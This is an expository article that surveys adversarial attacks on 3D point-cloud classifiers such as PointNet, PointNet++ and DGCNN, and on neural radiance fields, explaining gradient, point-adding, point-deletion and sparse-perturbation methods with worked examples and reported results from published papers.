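# Adversarial examples against 3D point clouds and neural radiance fields

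## Point clouds, radiance fields and how attacks on them differ from attacks on images

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns photographs, but models that process 3D data have the same weakness, and some attacks are specific to point clouds or radiance fields. A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D coordinates sampled from the surface of an object or scene. Depth cameras and LiDAR, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars, produce point clouds. A radiance field is a function that gives the density and colour at every point of a scene. Software reconstructs it from photographs and can then render the scene from any camera position, including positions where no photograph was taken.

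The standard example of an adversarial attack is still one on an image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by .007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. People could not see the difference, but GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier at the time, labelled the altered picture a gibbon.

The computation is short. Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L$, a number that measures how far the output is from the true label $y$. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input $x$ to raise the loss:

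$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The sign function keeps this direction but discards the gradient's magnitude, and $\epsilon$ sets how far every value moves. $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make under a stated distance measure. Later attacks mostly repeat the step many times with a smaller step size, and move the input back within the budget whenever it exceeds it. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

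Goodfellow and colleagues argued that high dimension is enough to explain why such a tiny change can affect a model's output. Take a model that multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight of average size $m$ and adds up the results. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon = 0.007$ and $m = 0.1$, one input contributes only 0.0007, but the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image together contribute about 105. Deep networks aren't linear, so this is only an approximation for them, but the attack still works on them.

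### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer $t$. The targeted attacker therefore lowers the loss for $t$ instead of raising the loss for the correct answer. In the notation of *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the step becomes $x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$. Targeted attacks are harder because, with 40 classes, only one of the 39 wrong answers counts as a success. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attack it measures. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018), the first extensive study of attacks on point-cloud models, tested only targeted attacks because untargeted attacks were easier for its methods.

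Attackers also differ in what they know about the victim model, the model they are trying to fool. A white-box attacker has the architecture and parameters, and so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Naderi and Bajić (2023) place grey-box attacks, where the attacker has some of the details, in between in their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*. Without gradients, an attacker can still query the model repeatedly or try a transfer attack, computing the altered input on a different model and using it against the victim. Transfer attacks can work because models with different architectures often misclassify the same adversarial example, as Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted.

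White-box access is the sensible way to test a defence, even if it may seem unrealistic, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails when the secret leaks. The strictest white-box test is the adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Results are reported as attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim, or as robust accuracy, the share that the victim model still classifies correctly. For targeted attacks the two don't add up to 100%, because an attack can miss its target class and still cause a misclassification.

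### How a network classifies a point cloud

An image classifier can rely on the pixel grid, because the same pixel has the same neighbours in every picture. The points in a point cloud have no fixed order, so a classifier should give the same answer for a chair described by 1,024 points, whatever order they are listed in. Ordinary networks handle this badly. In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) fed raw coordinate lists to a plain network and got 24.2% accuracy on a 40-category benchmark, or 45.0% if they sorted the points first. Their own design reached 87.1% in its basic form.

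PointNet works in three steps. A small network $h$ reads each point separately and turns its three coordinates into $K$ numbers, or features; every point goes through the same copy of $h$. Max pooling then keeps, for each feature, the largest value that any point reached, and discards the rest. A final classifier $\gamma$ turns those $K$ maxima into a score for each class:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \gamma\Big(\max_{i}\, h(x_i)\Big)$$

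The maximum of a set doesn't depend on the order of its members, so shuffling the points does nothing.

Max pooling has another consequence, and attackers care about it a great deal. Take a cloud of three points and a network with only two features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Point A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Point B | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Point C | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The classifier receives only (0.9, 0.7), where the first number comes from point A and the second from point B. Deleting point C leaves this input unchanged, so the classifier's answer cannot change. Deleting A changes the input to (0.5, 0.7), which might belong to a different class. A and B are this cloud's critical points, meaning that their features survive max pooling and so determine the output.

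C can also move without changing the output, as long as neither of its features rises above the current maximum for that feature. If it moves to a position that gives it features (0.5, 0.8), it replaces B as the maximum for the second feature. The same test applies to new points, so adding one with features (0.3, 0.6) has no effect on the output. Qi and colleagues call the set of all positions that pass this test the upper-bound shape. Any cloud that contains the critical points and stays within the upper-bound shape gives exactly the same output as the original. C has a gradient of zero because small movements of C don't change the output, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find where a large movement would help.

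Qi and colleagues proved that a cloud has at most $K$ critical points, but their network, PointNet, has $K = 1{,}024$ and their clouds have 1,024 points, so the bound rules out nothing at those settings. Their experiments give stronger evidence of robustness. When they deleted half the points, PointNet's accuracy fell by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose which to keep. In a similar test, VoxNet, an older network that sorts points into a grid of small cubes, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%. PointNet also stayed above 80% when a fifth of the points were random outliers, provided its training data had included outliers.

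That is robustness to random deletion, but an attacker who knows which points are critical can target them. The first attacks on point clouds used critical points to decide where to add new ones. The full PointNet, which scores 89.2%, also includes two extra networks that rotate or otherwise align the cloud and its features before pooling. These networks have their own max pooling, so a point that looks irrelevant in the main network may still influence the answer through the alignment.

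PointNet processes each point separately until the pooling step, and its successors mostly try to fix that. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) applies PointNet to small overlapping neighbourhoods, then to groups of neighbourhoods, and so on until one description covers the whole cloud. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced DGCNN, which computes features for pairs of neighbouring points and recalculates at each layer which points count as neighbours. Point transformers use attention to calculate, from the points themselves, how much weight to give each neighbour. In all of these networks, moving one point also changes the features of the points around it, so the accounting in the toy table holds only roughly.

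Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* that image networks usually pool over small windows, such as 2 × 2 pixels, while a point-cloud classifier pools over about 1,024 points at once. A single well-placed point can therefore set the value of a feature for the entire object.

Most experiments use ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 computer-designed models in 40 categories, mostly man-made objects, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points evenly from each model's surface and scale them to fit a sphere of radius 1. Real scans are messier, because point density varies with distance and viewing angle and the far side of the object is missing. The usual harder alternative is ScanObjectNN, which has about 15,000 objects in 15 categories, cut out of real indoor scans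 with stray background and missing parts.

### How a radiance field turns photographs into a scene

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, stores a whole scene in the weights of one network. Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF*, trained a network that takes a position in space and a viewing direction and returns a density $\sigma$ and a colour $\mathbf{c}$. Colour may depend on the viewing direction, because shiny things look different from different sides, but density depends only on position. This pushes the network towards one coherent scene, since a wall can't be present for one camera and absent for another.

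To render a pixel, the program sends a ray from the camera through that pixel and adds up the colour it meets between a near limit $a$ and a far limit $b$. Write $\sigma(t)$ for the density at distance $t$ along the ray, and $\mathbf{c}(t)$ for the colour there as the camera sees it. The pixel's colour is then

$$C = \int_a^b \mathbf{c}(t)\,\sigma(t)\,T(t)\,dt, \qquad T(t) = e^{-\int_a^t \sigma(s)\,ds}$$

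Density at a point is the chance, per unit of length, that the ray stops there. $T(t)$, the transmittance, is the chance that the ray gets as far as $t$ without hitting anything. The pixel is thus an average of the colours along the ray, and each colour counts in proportion to the chance that the ray both reaches it and stops. A computer can't evaluate infinitely many points, so it takes $N$ samples with gaps $\delta_i$ between them and computes a sum:

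$$\hat{C} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{c}_i\,\alpha_i\,T_i, \qquad \alpha_i = 1 - e^{-\sigma_i \delta_i}, \qquad T_i = \prod_{j<i}(1 - \alpha_j)$$

The number $\alpha_i$ is the opacity of sample $i$. Suppose a ray has three samples with opacities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5. Their weights in the final colour are 0.1, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09, so the middle sample, presumably the visible surface, dominates. If the first opacity rises to 0.9, the weights become 0.9, 0.08 and 0.01, and the first sample almost hides the surface. Changing a sample's density alters its own weight and that of every sample behind it, while changing its colour alters only one term of the sum.

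Fitting a NeRF means rendering the photographed views, measuring the squared difference between rendered and real pixels, and adjusting the network by gradient descent to reduce it. Each scene gets its own network. Mildenhall and colleagues used 20 to 62 photographs for each real scene, and fitting a network took one to two days on a single graphics processor. They judged the results partly by PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which measures in decibels how closely a rendered image matches a reference. Every drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error. Their model averaged 31.01 decibels on eight synthetic scenes with 100 photographs each, and 27.78 with 25.

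Gaussian splatting (3DGS) keeps the rendering sum but drops the neural network. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) represents a scene as 1 to 5 million fuzzy, semi-transparent ellipsoids called Gaussians. Each one stores a position, a size and orientation, an opacity, and coefficients that give its colour from each direction. The renderer projects the Gaussians onto the image plane, sorts them by depth and blends them front to back with the same weights $T_i\alpha_i$ as above. It doesn't sample empty space, so it can render 30 or more frames a second at 1080p. Fitting adds and removes Gaussians, so the number in the finished scene depends on the photographs.

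Both methods start from scratch for every scene. A single-pass model is instead trained once on many scenes, and can then reconstruct a new one from a few photographs, the source views, without further training. Generalizable NeRFs are one kind. *NeRFool* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which an image network first extracts features from each source view. For every sample along a ray, the model calculates where that 3D position would appear in each photograph, takes the features there, and uses them to predict density and colour.

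The two approaches are open to different kinds of attack. When a user fits a radiance field to one scene, the photographs are training data, so tampering with them is data poisoning. In a single-pass model, the photographs are the input to a network that is already trained, as the panda image was. An attacker can compute gradients from the rendered pixels back through the sum and the network to the photographs, and use those gradients to decide how to alter them.

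### Measuring how much a point cloud has changed

An attack needs a budget, and a budget needs a measure of distance. If the attacker only moves points, each point $x_i$ has a known new position $x'_i$, and the measures from image work still apply. The $\ell_2$ distance squares the length of every displacement, adds up the squares and takes the root:

$$\ell_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \lVert x'_i - x_i \rVert^2}$$

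Some authors define the $\ell_\infty$ distance as the largest displacement of any point, and others as the largest change in any single coordinate. The two can differ by a factor of up to $\sqrt{3}$.

These measures break down when the attacker adds or deletes points, because the pairing disappears. Hausdorff and Chamfer distances get around this by pairing each point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. For an original cloud $S$ and an altered cloud $S'$ with $|S'|$ points, Xiang and colleagues define them as

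$$D_H = \max_{y \in S'} \min_{x \in S} \lVert x - y \rVert^2, \qquad D_C = \frac{1}{|S'|} \sum_{y \in S'} \min_{x \in S} \lVert x - y \rVert^2$$

Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any altered point to its nearest original point, and Chamfer distance is the average of these distances. Definitions vary between papers. Naderi and Bajić sum the Chamfer distance over both directions, from the altered cloud to the original and back, and mention averaging as an option.

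The measured size of a change to a point cloud can depend on the direction of comparison. If an attacker keeps every original point and adds one far away, a measure that runs from the original cloud to the altered one gives zero, because every original point still has a neighbour at distance zero. The measures used by Xiang and colleagues run from the altered cloud to the original, so they detect the added point. They would miss a deletion, because every remaining point is where it was, but Xiang and colleagues don't allow deletions. In the survey by Naderi and Bajić, the Hausdorff formula runs from original to altered, although the description in words runs from altered to original. The formula therefore gives zero for an attack that only adds points.

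Which attacks count as small also depends on the choice of measure. Suppose one attacker moves a single point in a cloud of 1,024 points by 0.32 into empty space, while another moves every point by 0.01. Suppose also that each moved point is still closer to its own starting place than to any other original point.

| Measure | One point moves 0.32 | Every point moves 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 0.32 | 0.32 |
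| Average one-way squared Chamfer | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| One-way squared Hausdorff | 0.1024 | 0.0001 |

The second attacker's perturbation has an $\ell_2$ norm of $\sqrt{1{,}024 \times 0.01^2} = 0.32$, the same as the first's. The averaged Chamfer distance is also the same for both, at $0.32^2 / 1{,}024 = 0.01^2 = 0.0001$. But the first attack leaves one point floating, displaced by about a third of the object's radius, while the second leaves the surface faintly rough. Only measures based on the largest displacement distinguish the two.

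For small shifts, we can reasonably assume that each point's nearest neighbour in the original cloud is its own starting position. If 1,024 points are spread over a sphere of radius 1, the typical gap is about 0.11, so a shift of 0.01 leaves nearly every point closest to where it began. The assumption fails for a point that slides 0.32 along the surface, because it passes several others and ends up close to one of them. The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances are then almost zero, but the $\ell_2$ distance is still 0.32.

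### What changes in the move from images to 3D

An image attack changes pixel values at fixed positions, but the values in a point cloud are the positions of its points. Xiang and colleagues give this lack of a fixed grid as their first reason why image attacks don't suit point clouds. Their claim is somewhat too broad, because gradient steps also work on coordinates, and their own attack that moves points uses an ordinary $\ell_2$ penalty. The difficulty is that even a small step may move a point off the object's surface, whereas a slightly brighter pixel stays in its place in the image.

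An attacker can also add or remove points, but not pixels. Xiang and colleagues note that points can be added anywhere in space, which makes the set of possible attacks enormous. Naderi and Bajić say that adversarial examples are typically easier to make in 2D because images have fewer dimensions to perturb. Counting input values seems to show the opposite, since a cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates and the 224 × 224 colour image above has 150,528 values, about 49 times as many. By the $\epsilon m n$ argument, an attacker who only moves points has fewer small changes to add together, and the large search space comes from being able to add points anywhere.

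The perturbation budget is also harder to justify for point clouds than for images. Goodfellow and colleagues based theirs on the precision of 8-bit images, which discard anything finer than 1/255 of their range, so a sensible classifier should not react to a smaller change. Point coordinates have no such step, and because every object is rescaled to the same sphere, the same budget allows different physical shifts on different objects. A shift of 0.01 is about 2 centimetres on a car 4.5 metres long and half a millimetre on a 10-centimetre mug. Researchers pick limits by convention. Sun and colleagues, for instance, tested $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.01 to 0.075 on coordinates that run from −1 to 1.

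One way to gauge the size of an attack is to compare it with the noise used to train PointNet. Qi and colleagues jittered every point during training with random noise of standard deviation 0.02 in each coordinate. Over 3,072 coordinates, that comes to an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.1, more than three times the 0.32 in the worked example. An attack can be much smaller than noise the model has learned to ignore because the effects of random shifts on the model's output mostly cancel out, while the attacker chooses shifts whose effects add up.

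An image file can hold any pixel values, but a LiDAR scanner can produce only certain point clouds. Each beam travels until it hits something and normally reports one distance, so the scanner won't return a point from inside a solid object or from empty air. This constrains attackers who must place a real object in front of a real sensor, though not those who can edit the data file. Xiang and colleagues concede in a footnote that how to carry out their point-adding attack in the real world is still an open question. Deleting points is more natural physically, since anything that blocks the beam removes the points behind it.

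Attackers of radiance fields usually alter the photographs, so they again work with a pixel grid and a perturbation budget in 8-bit values. The difficulty is that changes to flat pictures must damage a 3D result that people will view from other angles. Fu and colleagues list three differences from ordinary image attacks. First, it isn't obvious that small changes to a few 2D views can spoil the whole scene. Second, the rendering sum adds operations that an image classifier doesn't have, so the attacker has to find out whether density or colour is more vulnerable. Third, geometry ties the views together, so a change that ruins one view may also ruin others the attacker didn't target.

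Fitting a radiance field from scratch can make an attack harder, because one set of densities has to account for all the photographs. A change to a single photograph therefore conflicts with every other photograph of the same spot. The network can still fit part of the change as a colour that appears only from that direction, which leaves the other views mostly intact.

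## Moving, adding and deleting points

An attacker who can compute gradients can treat a point cloud's coordinates as one long list of numbers and run an image attack on them. The attacker can fix a perturbation budget and look for the most damaging change within it, or look for the smallest change that causes the desired mistake. Success rates from the two approaches are not directly comparable. An attack with no fixed budget can reach 100% by moving the points further, so its success rate is hard to interpret without the size of the change.

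### Gradient steps within a fixed budget

Let $x$ be the original cloud, $x^{(k)}$ the altered cloud after $k$ steps, and $\alpha$ the step size. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, one round of projected gradient descent is

$$z = x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = x + \min\Big(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert z - x \rVert_2}\Big)\,(z - x)$$

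The first line moves the points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The second line is the projection, which shrinks every point's displacement by the same factor if the total displacement $z - x$ is longer than $\epsilon$. If the limit applies to each coordinate instead, the attacker clips each coordinate of the displacement separately.

The scaling of the gradient matters more in 3D than in images. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) compares three ways to scale it. Taking the sign of each coordinate, as in the panda attack, restricts a point to a handful of directions, mostly diagonals. Scaling each point's gradient to the same length allows any direction, but every point that moves travels the same distance. Scaling the gradient of the whole cloud, as in the formula above, moves a point with ten times the gradient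 ten times as far, which can create outliers. In preliminary tests with repeated steps, success rates barely differed between the three, so the choice mostly affects how the altered cloud looks.

Repeating the step made much more difference. These are the untargeted success rates that Liu and colleagues report on ModelNet40, counting only clouds that the network had classified correctly beforehand:

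| Scaling of the gradient | Steps | PointNet | PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cloud ($\epsilon = 1$) | 1 | 58.8% | 36.5% |
| Whole cloud ($\epsilon = 1$) | 10 | 90.1% | 96.4% |
| Each point ($\epsilon = 0.05$) | 1 | 40.0% | 31.0% |
| Each point ($\epsilon = 0.05$) | 10 | 88.1% | 96.6% |

PointNet++ has a more complex design than PointNet and resists a single-step attack better, but it does worse against ten steps. A variant of the attack that keeps the points on the object's surface, a constraint covered in the next section, succeeded only 26.0% of the time against PointNet.

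Some of these successes were easy because ModelNet40 has pairs of categories, such as chair and stool, that people can't reliably tell apart either. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on 16 categories with more distinct shapes. The success rate of the ten-step attack with whole-cloud scaling fell to 74.2% on PointNet, still far above the one-step version's 39.8%. The ten-step attack also moved the points less, with an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.6 compared with 1.0.

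The same measurements seem to show an effect of PointNet's max pooling. If the one-step attack with equal step lengths had moved all 1,024 points by 0.05, the total distance would have been 1.6. The measured average was 1.2, which means that a little over half the points moved. The others presumably had a gradient of zero because the pooling discarded all their features.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, ran a similar attack on PointNet with a Chamfer budget. They lowered the score of the correct class directly, took normalised steps and stopped when the budget ran out. Accuracy on ModelNet40 fell from 89.20% to 86.58% at a budget of 0.01, to 59.21% at 0.02, and to zero at 0.06. Their Chamfer distance averages unsquared distances, so at a budget of 0.02 the altered points lie on average 0.02 from the nearest original point.

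### Finding the smallest change that works

The other approach adapts an attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner devised for images. Xiang and colleagues carried it over to point clouds by minimising

$$f(x') + \lambda\, D(x, x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x')\Big)$$

Here $Z_i(x')$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, $t$ is the target class, $D$ is a distance such as $\ell_2$, and $\lambda$ weights the distance. The term $f$ measures how far the target class's score falls below the highest score. If a bottle scores 8 as a bottle and 5 as a vase, and the target is vase, then $f$ is 3. Gradient steps shrink this gap until vase has the highest score. Then $f$ is zero and only the distance term has a gradient, which pulls the points back towards their starting positions. The search therefore settles near the boundary between the classes, on a cloud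 that the network only just labels a vase.

If $\lambda$ is too large, the points hardly move and the attack fails, and if it is too small, the attack works but the damage is obvious. Xiang and colleagues find a suitable value by binary search. After a success they try a larger $\lambda$, which demands a smaller change, and after a failure they try a smaller $\lambda$. They run ten rounds and keep the smallest change that fooled the network. This takes much more computing than an attack with a fixed budget. *Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which optimises in the same way, used ten rounds of search and 500 gradient steps, while the repeated attacks in the table above took ten steps in all.

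For their main experiment, Xiang and colleagues picked 25 test objects from each of ModelNet40's ten largest classes and tried to make PointNet classify each object as each of the other nine classes. All 2,250 attacks succeeded. The mean $\ell_2$ distance was 0.3032 overall and ranged from 0.0874 for the easiest pair of classes to 0.4674 for the hardest.

A perturbation of 0.3032 spread evenly over 1,024 points would move each point by about 0.01, but the actual movements were very uneven. About 80% of the points moved less than 0.005, and most of the rest stayed within 0.03. Max pooling would produce this pattern because it leaves many points without a gradient.

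The other two groups needed larger budgets. The average movement per point here was at most 0.01, a budget at which Zhang and colleagues had barely reduced PointNet's accuracy, even though they counted any wrong answer as a success. Liu and colleagues also tried targeted attacks on their 16 categories. Even when they raised $\epsilon$ from 1 to 5, enough to move every point by 0.16, they succeeded only 79.6% of the time. The comparison is inexact because the classes and training runs differ. But all three groups attacked PointNet, and the large differences suggest that a weak search can make the same design look several times as robust as it is.

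### Adding points, clusters and small airplanes

Xiang and colleagues add points by placing copies at critical points and then shifting only the copies, minimising the same objective with Hausdorff or Chamfer distance as $D$. The copies don't affect PointNet's output until they move, because a duplicate has the same features as the original and leaves every maximum unchanged. Starting at critical points helps because small movements there are more likely to change a pooled feature. The attacker can discard copies that barely move, since they add nothing to the shape.

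The attack achieved 100% targeted success with either Hausdorff or Chamfer distance. With Hausdorff distance, it added 88 points on average, and the farthest lay 0.18 from the object. With Chamfer distance, it added only 51, but some were as far away as 0.42, because Chamfer distance is an average and one distant point barely raises it.

Loose points around an object look like noise, and a filter could remove them as outliers. Xiang and colleagues therefore also tried adding compact groups of points, which could pass for separate objects. They needed a different starting position, because a tight group easily gets stuck near the place where it begins. So they took eight objects of the *target* class, collected the 32 most influential critical points of each, and ran DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed points and discards stragglers. The largest groups mark places where the target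 class often has features that matter to PointNet. Each group became a cluster of 32 points, which the attack then adjusted by minimising

$$f(x') + \lambda \sum_i \Big( D_{\mathrm{far}}(S_i) + \mu\, D_C(S_0, S_i) \Big)$$

$S_0$ is the original object and $S_i$ is the $i$-th cluster. $D_{\mathrm{far}}$ is the distance between the two points farthest apart in a cluster. This term keeps the cluster small, and the Chamfer term $D_C$ keeps the cluster close to the object. The weight $\mu$ was 0.1.

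In the last version the added shapes were miniature airplanes, standing in for small drones that an attacker might hover around an object. Each began as a real airplane from the dataset, shrunk to three tenths of its size and sampled at 64 points. An $\ell_2$ penalty on changes to its shape replaced the penalty on width. Success rates for both kinds of shape depended heavily on how many the attacker could add:

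| Shapes added | Clusters, average | Clusters, hardest pair of classes | Airplanes, average | Airplanes, hardest pair of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 64.0% | 93.8% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 80.0% | 97.3% | 56.0% |

Success rates were far below the average for some pairs of classes. With one cluster, the attack almost never worked on its hardest pair, and with three airplanes, it fooled PointNet only about half the time on the hardest pair for that method. A single cluster was also not very compact, averaging 0.54 across on an object that fits in a sphere of radius 1. With three clusters, the average width fell to 0.18.

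Zhang and colleagues had much less success with adding points. They started the new points at random positions and moved them by gradient steps. Adding 32 points reduced PointNet's accuracy only from 89.20% to about 84%. Adding 100 reduced it to 75.12%, even with a Chamfer budget of 2.0, which lets the new points be, on average, a sphere's diameter away from the object. Better starting positions and a longer search probably explain part of the difference from the 100% success above.

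### Deleting points

A point is either deleted or kept, so the attacker can't follow a gradient directly and needs another way to estimate how much each point matters. The attacker can test deleting each point individually, but there are far too many possible groups of points to test them all.

For PointNet, Zhang and colleagues use the pooling step to estimate the damage from deleting each point. Deleting a critical point lowers each feature it determined to that feature's second-largest value in the cloud. The attacker multiplies each drop by the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to that feature and adds up the products. Points that determine no features get a total of zero. The attacker deletes the point with the highest total, recalculates and repeats.

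The three-point cloud from the previous section shows why the recalculation is necessary. Its features were (0.9, 0.1) for A, (0.2, 0.7) for B and (0.5, 0.4) for C. Suppose the correct class's score rises by 2 for each unit of feature 1 and by 1 for each unit of feature 2. Deleting A lowers feature 1 from 0.9 to 0.5, which reduces the score by 0.8. Deleting B lowers feature 2 from 0.7 to 0.4, which reduces the score by 0.3, and deleting C has no effect. Once A is gone, however, C determines feature 1. Deleting C then lowers that feature from 0.5 to 0.2 and reduces the score by 0.6, so C is now the most important point.

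Deleting 40 points this way reduced PointNet's accuracy to 78.89%, and deleting 200 reduced it to 67.58%. This lowered accuracy more than random deletion did, but much less than the gradient attacks that move points.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, found a stronger method that also works on networks without a single pooling step. Instead of deleting a point, they move it to the centre of the cloud. Surface points describe the object's shape, but a point at the centre looks the same for every object, so it should carry almost no information about the class. When they compared clouds with 100 points deleted to clouds with the same 100 points moved to the centre, PointNet gave both the same label in more than 95% of cases.

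A movement does have a gradient. Write $r_i$ for the distance of point $i$ from the centre, which they define by the median of each coordinate so that outliers don't shift it. The saliency score is

$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\, r_i^{\,1+\alpha}$$

If sliding the point inwards raises the loss, the derivative is negative and the score positive. The factor $r_i^{1+\alpha}$ comes from rescaling the distance and gives outlying points more weight. With $\alpha = 1$, the setting in the experiments, a point twice as far out counts four times as much for the same slope. One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all the points. The attacker deletes the five points with the highest scores, computes new scores for the rest, and continues until the allowance runs out. (The algorithm box in the paper has the highest and lowest scores the wrong way round, but the text and the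 formula are clear.)

Deleting 200 points by saliency cut PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 44.3%, compared with 87.7% for random deletion. PointNet++ fell to 58.5% and DGCNN to 64.2%. Zheng and colleagues also tried deleting the points that determined the most pooled features, which left PointNet at 58.1%. The saliency method, which approximates deleting a point by moving it to the centre, therefore beat two methods that took the critical points directly from the network. One possible reason is that a critical point often has a neighbour with nearly the same features. Deleting that point alone then does little damage, so its score is low even if the whole region matters. Moving a point to the centre takes it out of the region. The points the saliency method deletes do tend to lie close together, and often form a recognisable part such as the base of a lamp.

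But removing a recognisable part can change what the object is. Zheng and colleagues note that people also saw some of the damaged clouds as different objects. In those cases the original label may no longer be right, so the network's answer isn't clearly a mistake. The 44.3% therefore includes both errors that a person would not make and answers about objects that have become ambiguous.

They also report that deleting the *lowest*-scoring points raised PointNet's accuracy to 91.4%, and they compare the effect to removing noise. This improvement isn't available in practice, at least in this form, because the score depends on the loss for the correct label, and someone classifying an unknown object doesn't know that label.

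### Changing only a few points

Moving every point slightly is hard to do with a real object, which is one reason to study attacks that move only a few. Liu and colleagues developed an early one by adapting JSMA, an image attack that changes one pixel value at a time. In each of ten steps, the attack picks the point whose movement most favours the other classes over the correct one and moves it by 0.5 along every axis, a total distance of almost 0.9. It fooled PointNet in 56.4% of cases but PointNet++ in only 9.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that such large jumps have little effect on PointNet++ because it groups nearby points before comparing them.

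Choosing points one at a time is a shortcut, because a group's effect isn't the sum of its members' effects. In the three-point cloud, deleting C alone does nothing, but deleting A and C together does more damage than deleting A alone. The only sure way to find the best group is to compare groups, and there are more than $10^{66}$ ways to choose 36 points out of 1,024.

Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, wrote the choice into the objective. They give each point $p_i$ a switch $a_i$ that is either 0 or 1, and a displacement $e_i$, so that its new position is $p_i + a_i e_i$. The attack then minimises

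$$\lambda_1 \lVert a \rVert_0 + \lambda_2 D(P, P') + h(P')$$

The first term counts the switches that are on, the second measures how far the altered cloud $P'$ is from the original $P$, and $h$ is positive as long as the correct class still scores highest. Problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them efficiently. Gradient descent can't minimise the count either, because the count jumps from one whole number to the next. Kim and colleagues therefore let each switch take any value between 0 and 1 and penalise the sum of the switches instead. The gradient of the sum pushes every switch towards zero, and a switch stays above zero only if its point helps enough with the misclassification. Each switch starts at either 0.0001 or 0.9999, chosen at random. After 250 steps, the chosen group consists of every point whose switch isn't exactly zero.

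This untargeted attack fooled PointNet on ModelNet40 in 89.38% of cases and moved 36 points on average, under 4% of the cloud. On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, it succeeded in 91.72% of cases with 34 points. Adding points worked about as well as moving them, with 89.01% success from 38 added points. About half of the moved points were critical points, and about 80% were either critical points or very close to one. Choosing only from the critical points worked much worse. When Kim and colleagues adapted an older method that does this, it moved 50 points and succeeded only 18.99% of the time.

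In their comparison, an untargeted version of the attack by Xiang and colleagues moved 967 points and succeeded in 85.9% of cases. This version, which ran for 250 steps, was probably weaker than the original, which had a 100% success rate at the harder, targeted task. The 967 also includes every point that moved at all. Most points in the original experiments moved less than 0.005, so the gap between 967 and 36 exaggerates the difference between the two attacks.

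Other networks were harder to fool. DGCNN was the most robust, with an attack success rate of 62.16% and an average of 107 moved points. Zheng and colleagues had also found it the most robust to point deletion, and suggested that it depends more on the whole cloud than on particular points.

In December 2025, Tang and colleagues reported 100% success against DGCNN with only 62 moved points. They also reported 100% success against three other networks, moving 34 points for PointNet, 52 for a point transformer, and 49 for Mamba3D, a newer network of a different design. Their method, SCP (sparse and cooperative perturbation), tries to find points that have more effect when moved together than when moved separately.

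SCP starts with the 256 points that have the largest gradients and builds its group from these, one point at a time. The test for each candidate uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entries record how the slope along one coordinate changes when another coordinate moves, including coordinates of other points. Let $A$ be the block of the Hessian for the points already chosen, $C$ the block for the candidate, and $B$ the block that links them. The candidate joins if

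$$\lambda_{\min}\big(C - B^{\top} A^{-1} B\big) > -10^{-6}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. Apart from the small tolerance, this condition ensures that the loss curves upwards in every direction in which the chosen points can move. Once the group is complete, SCP finds the displacements with the Carlini-Wagner search. Testing candidates one at a time also saves computing. On PointNet it took about 12 seconds, compared with 88 for an analysis of the full Hessian, and the results were nearly identical.

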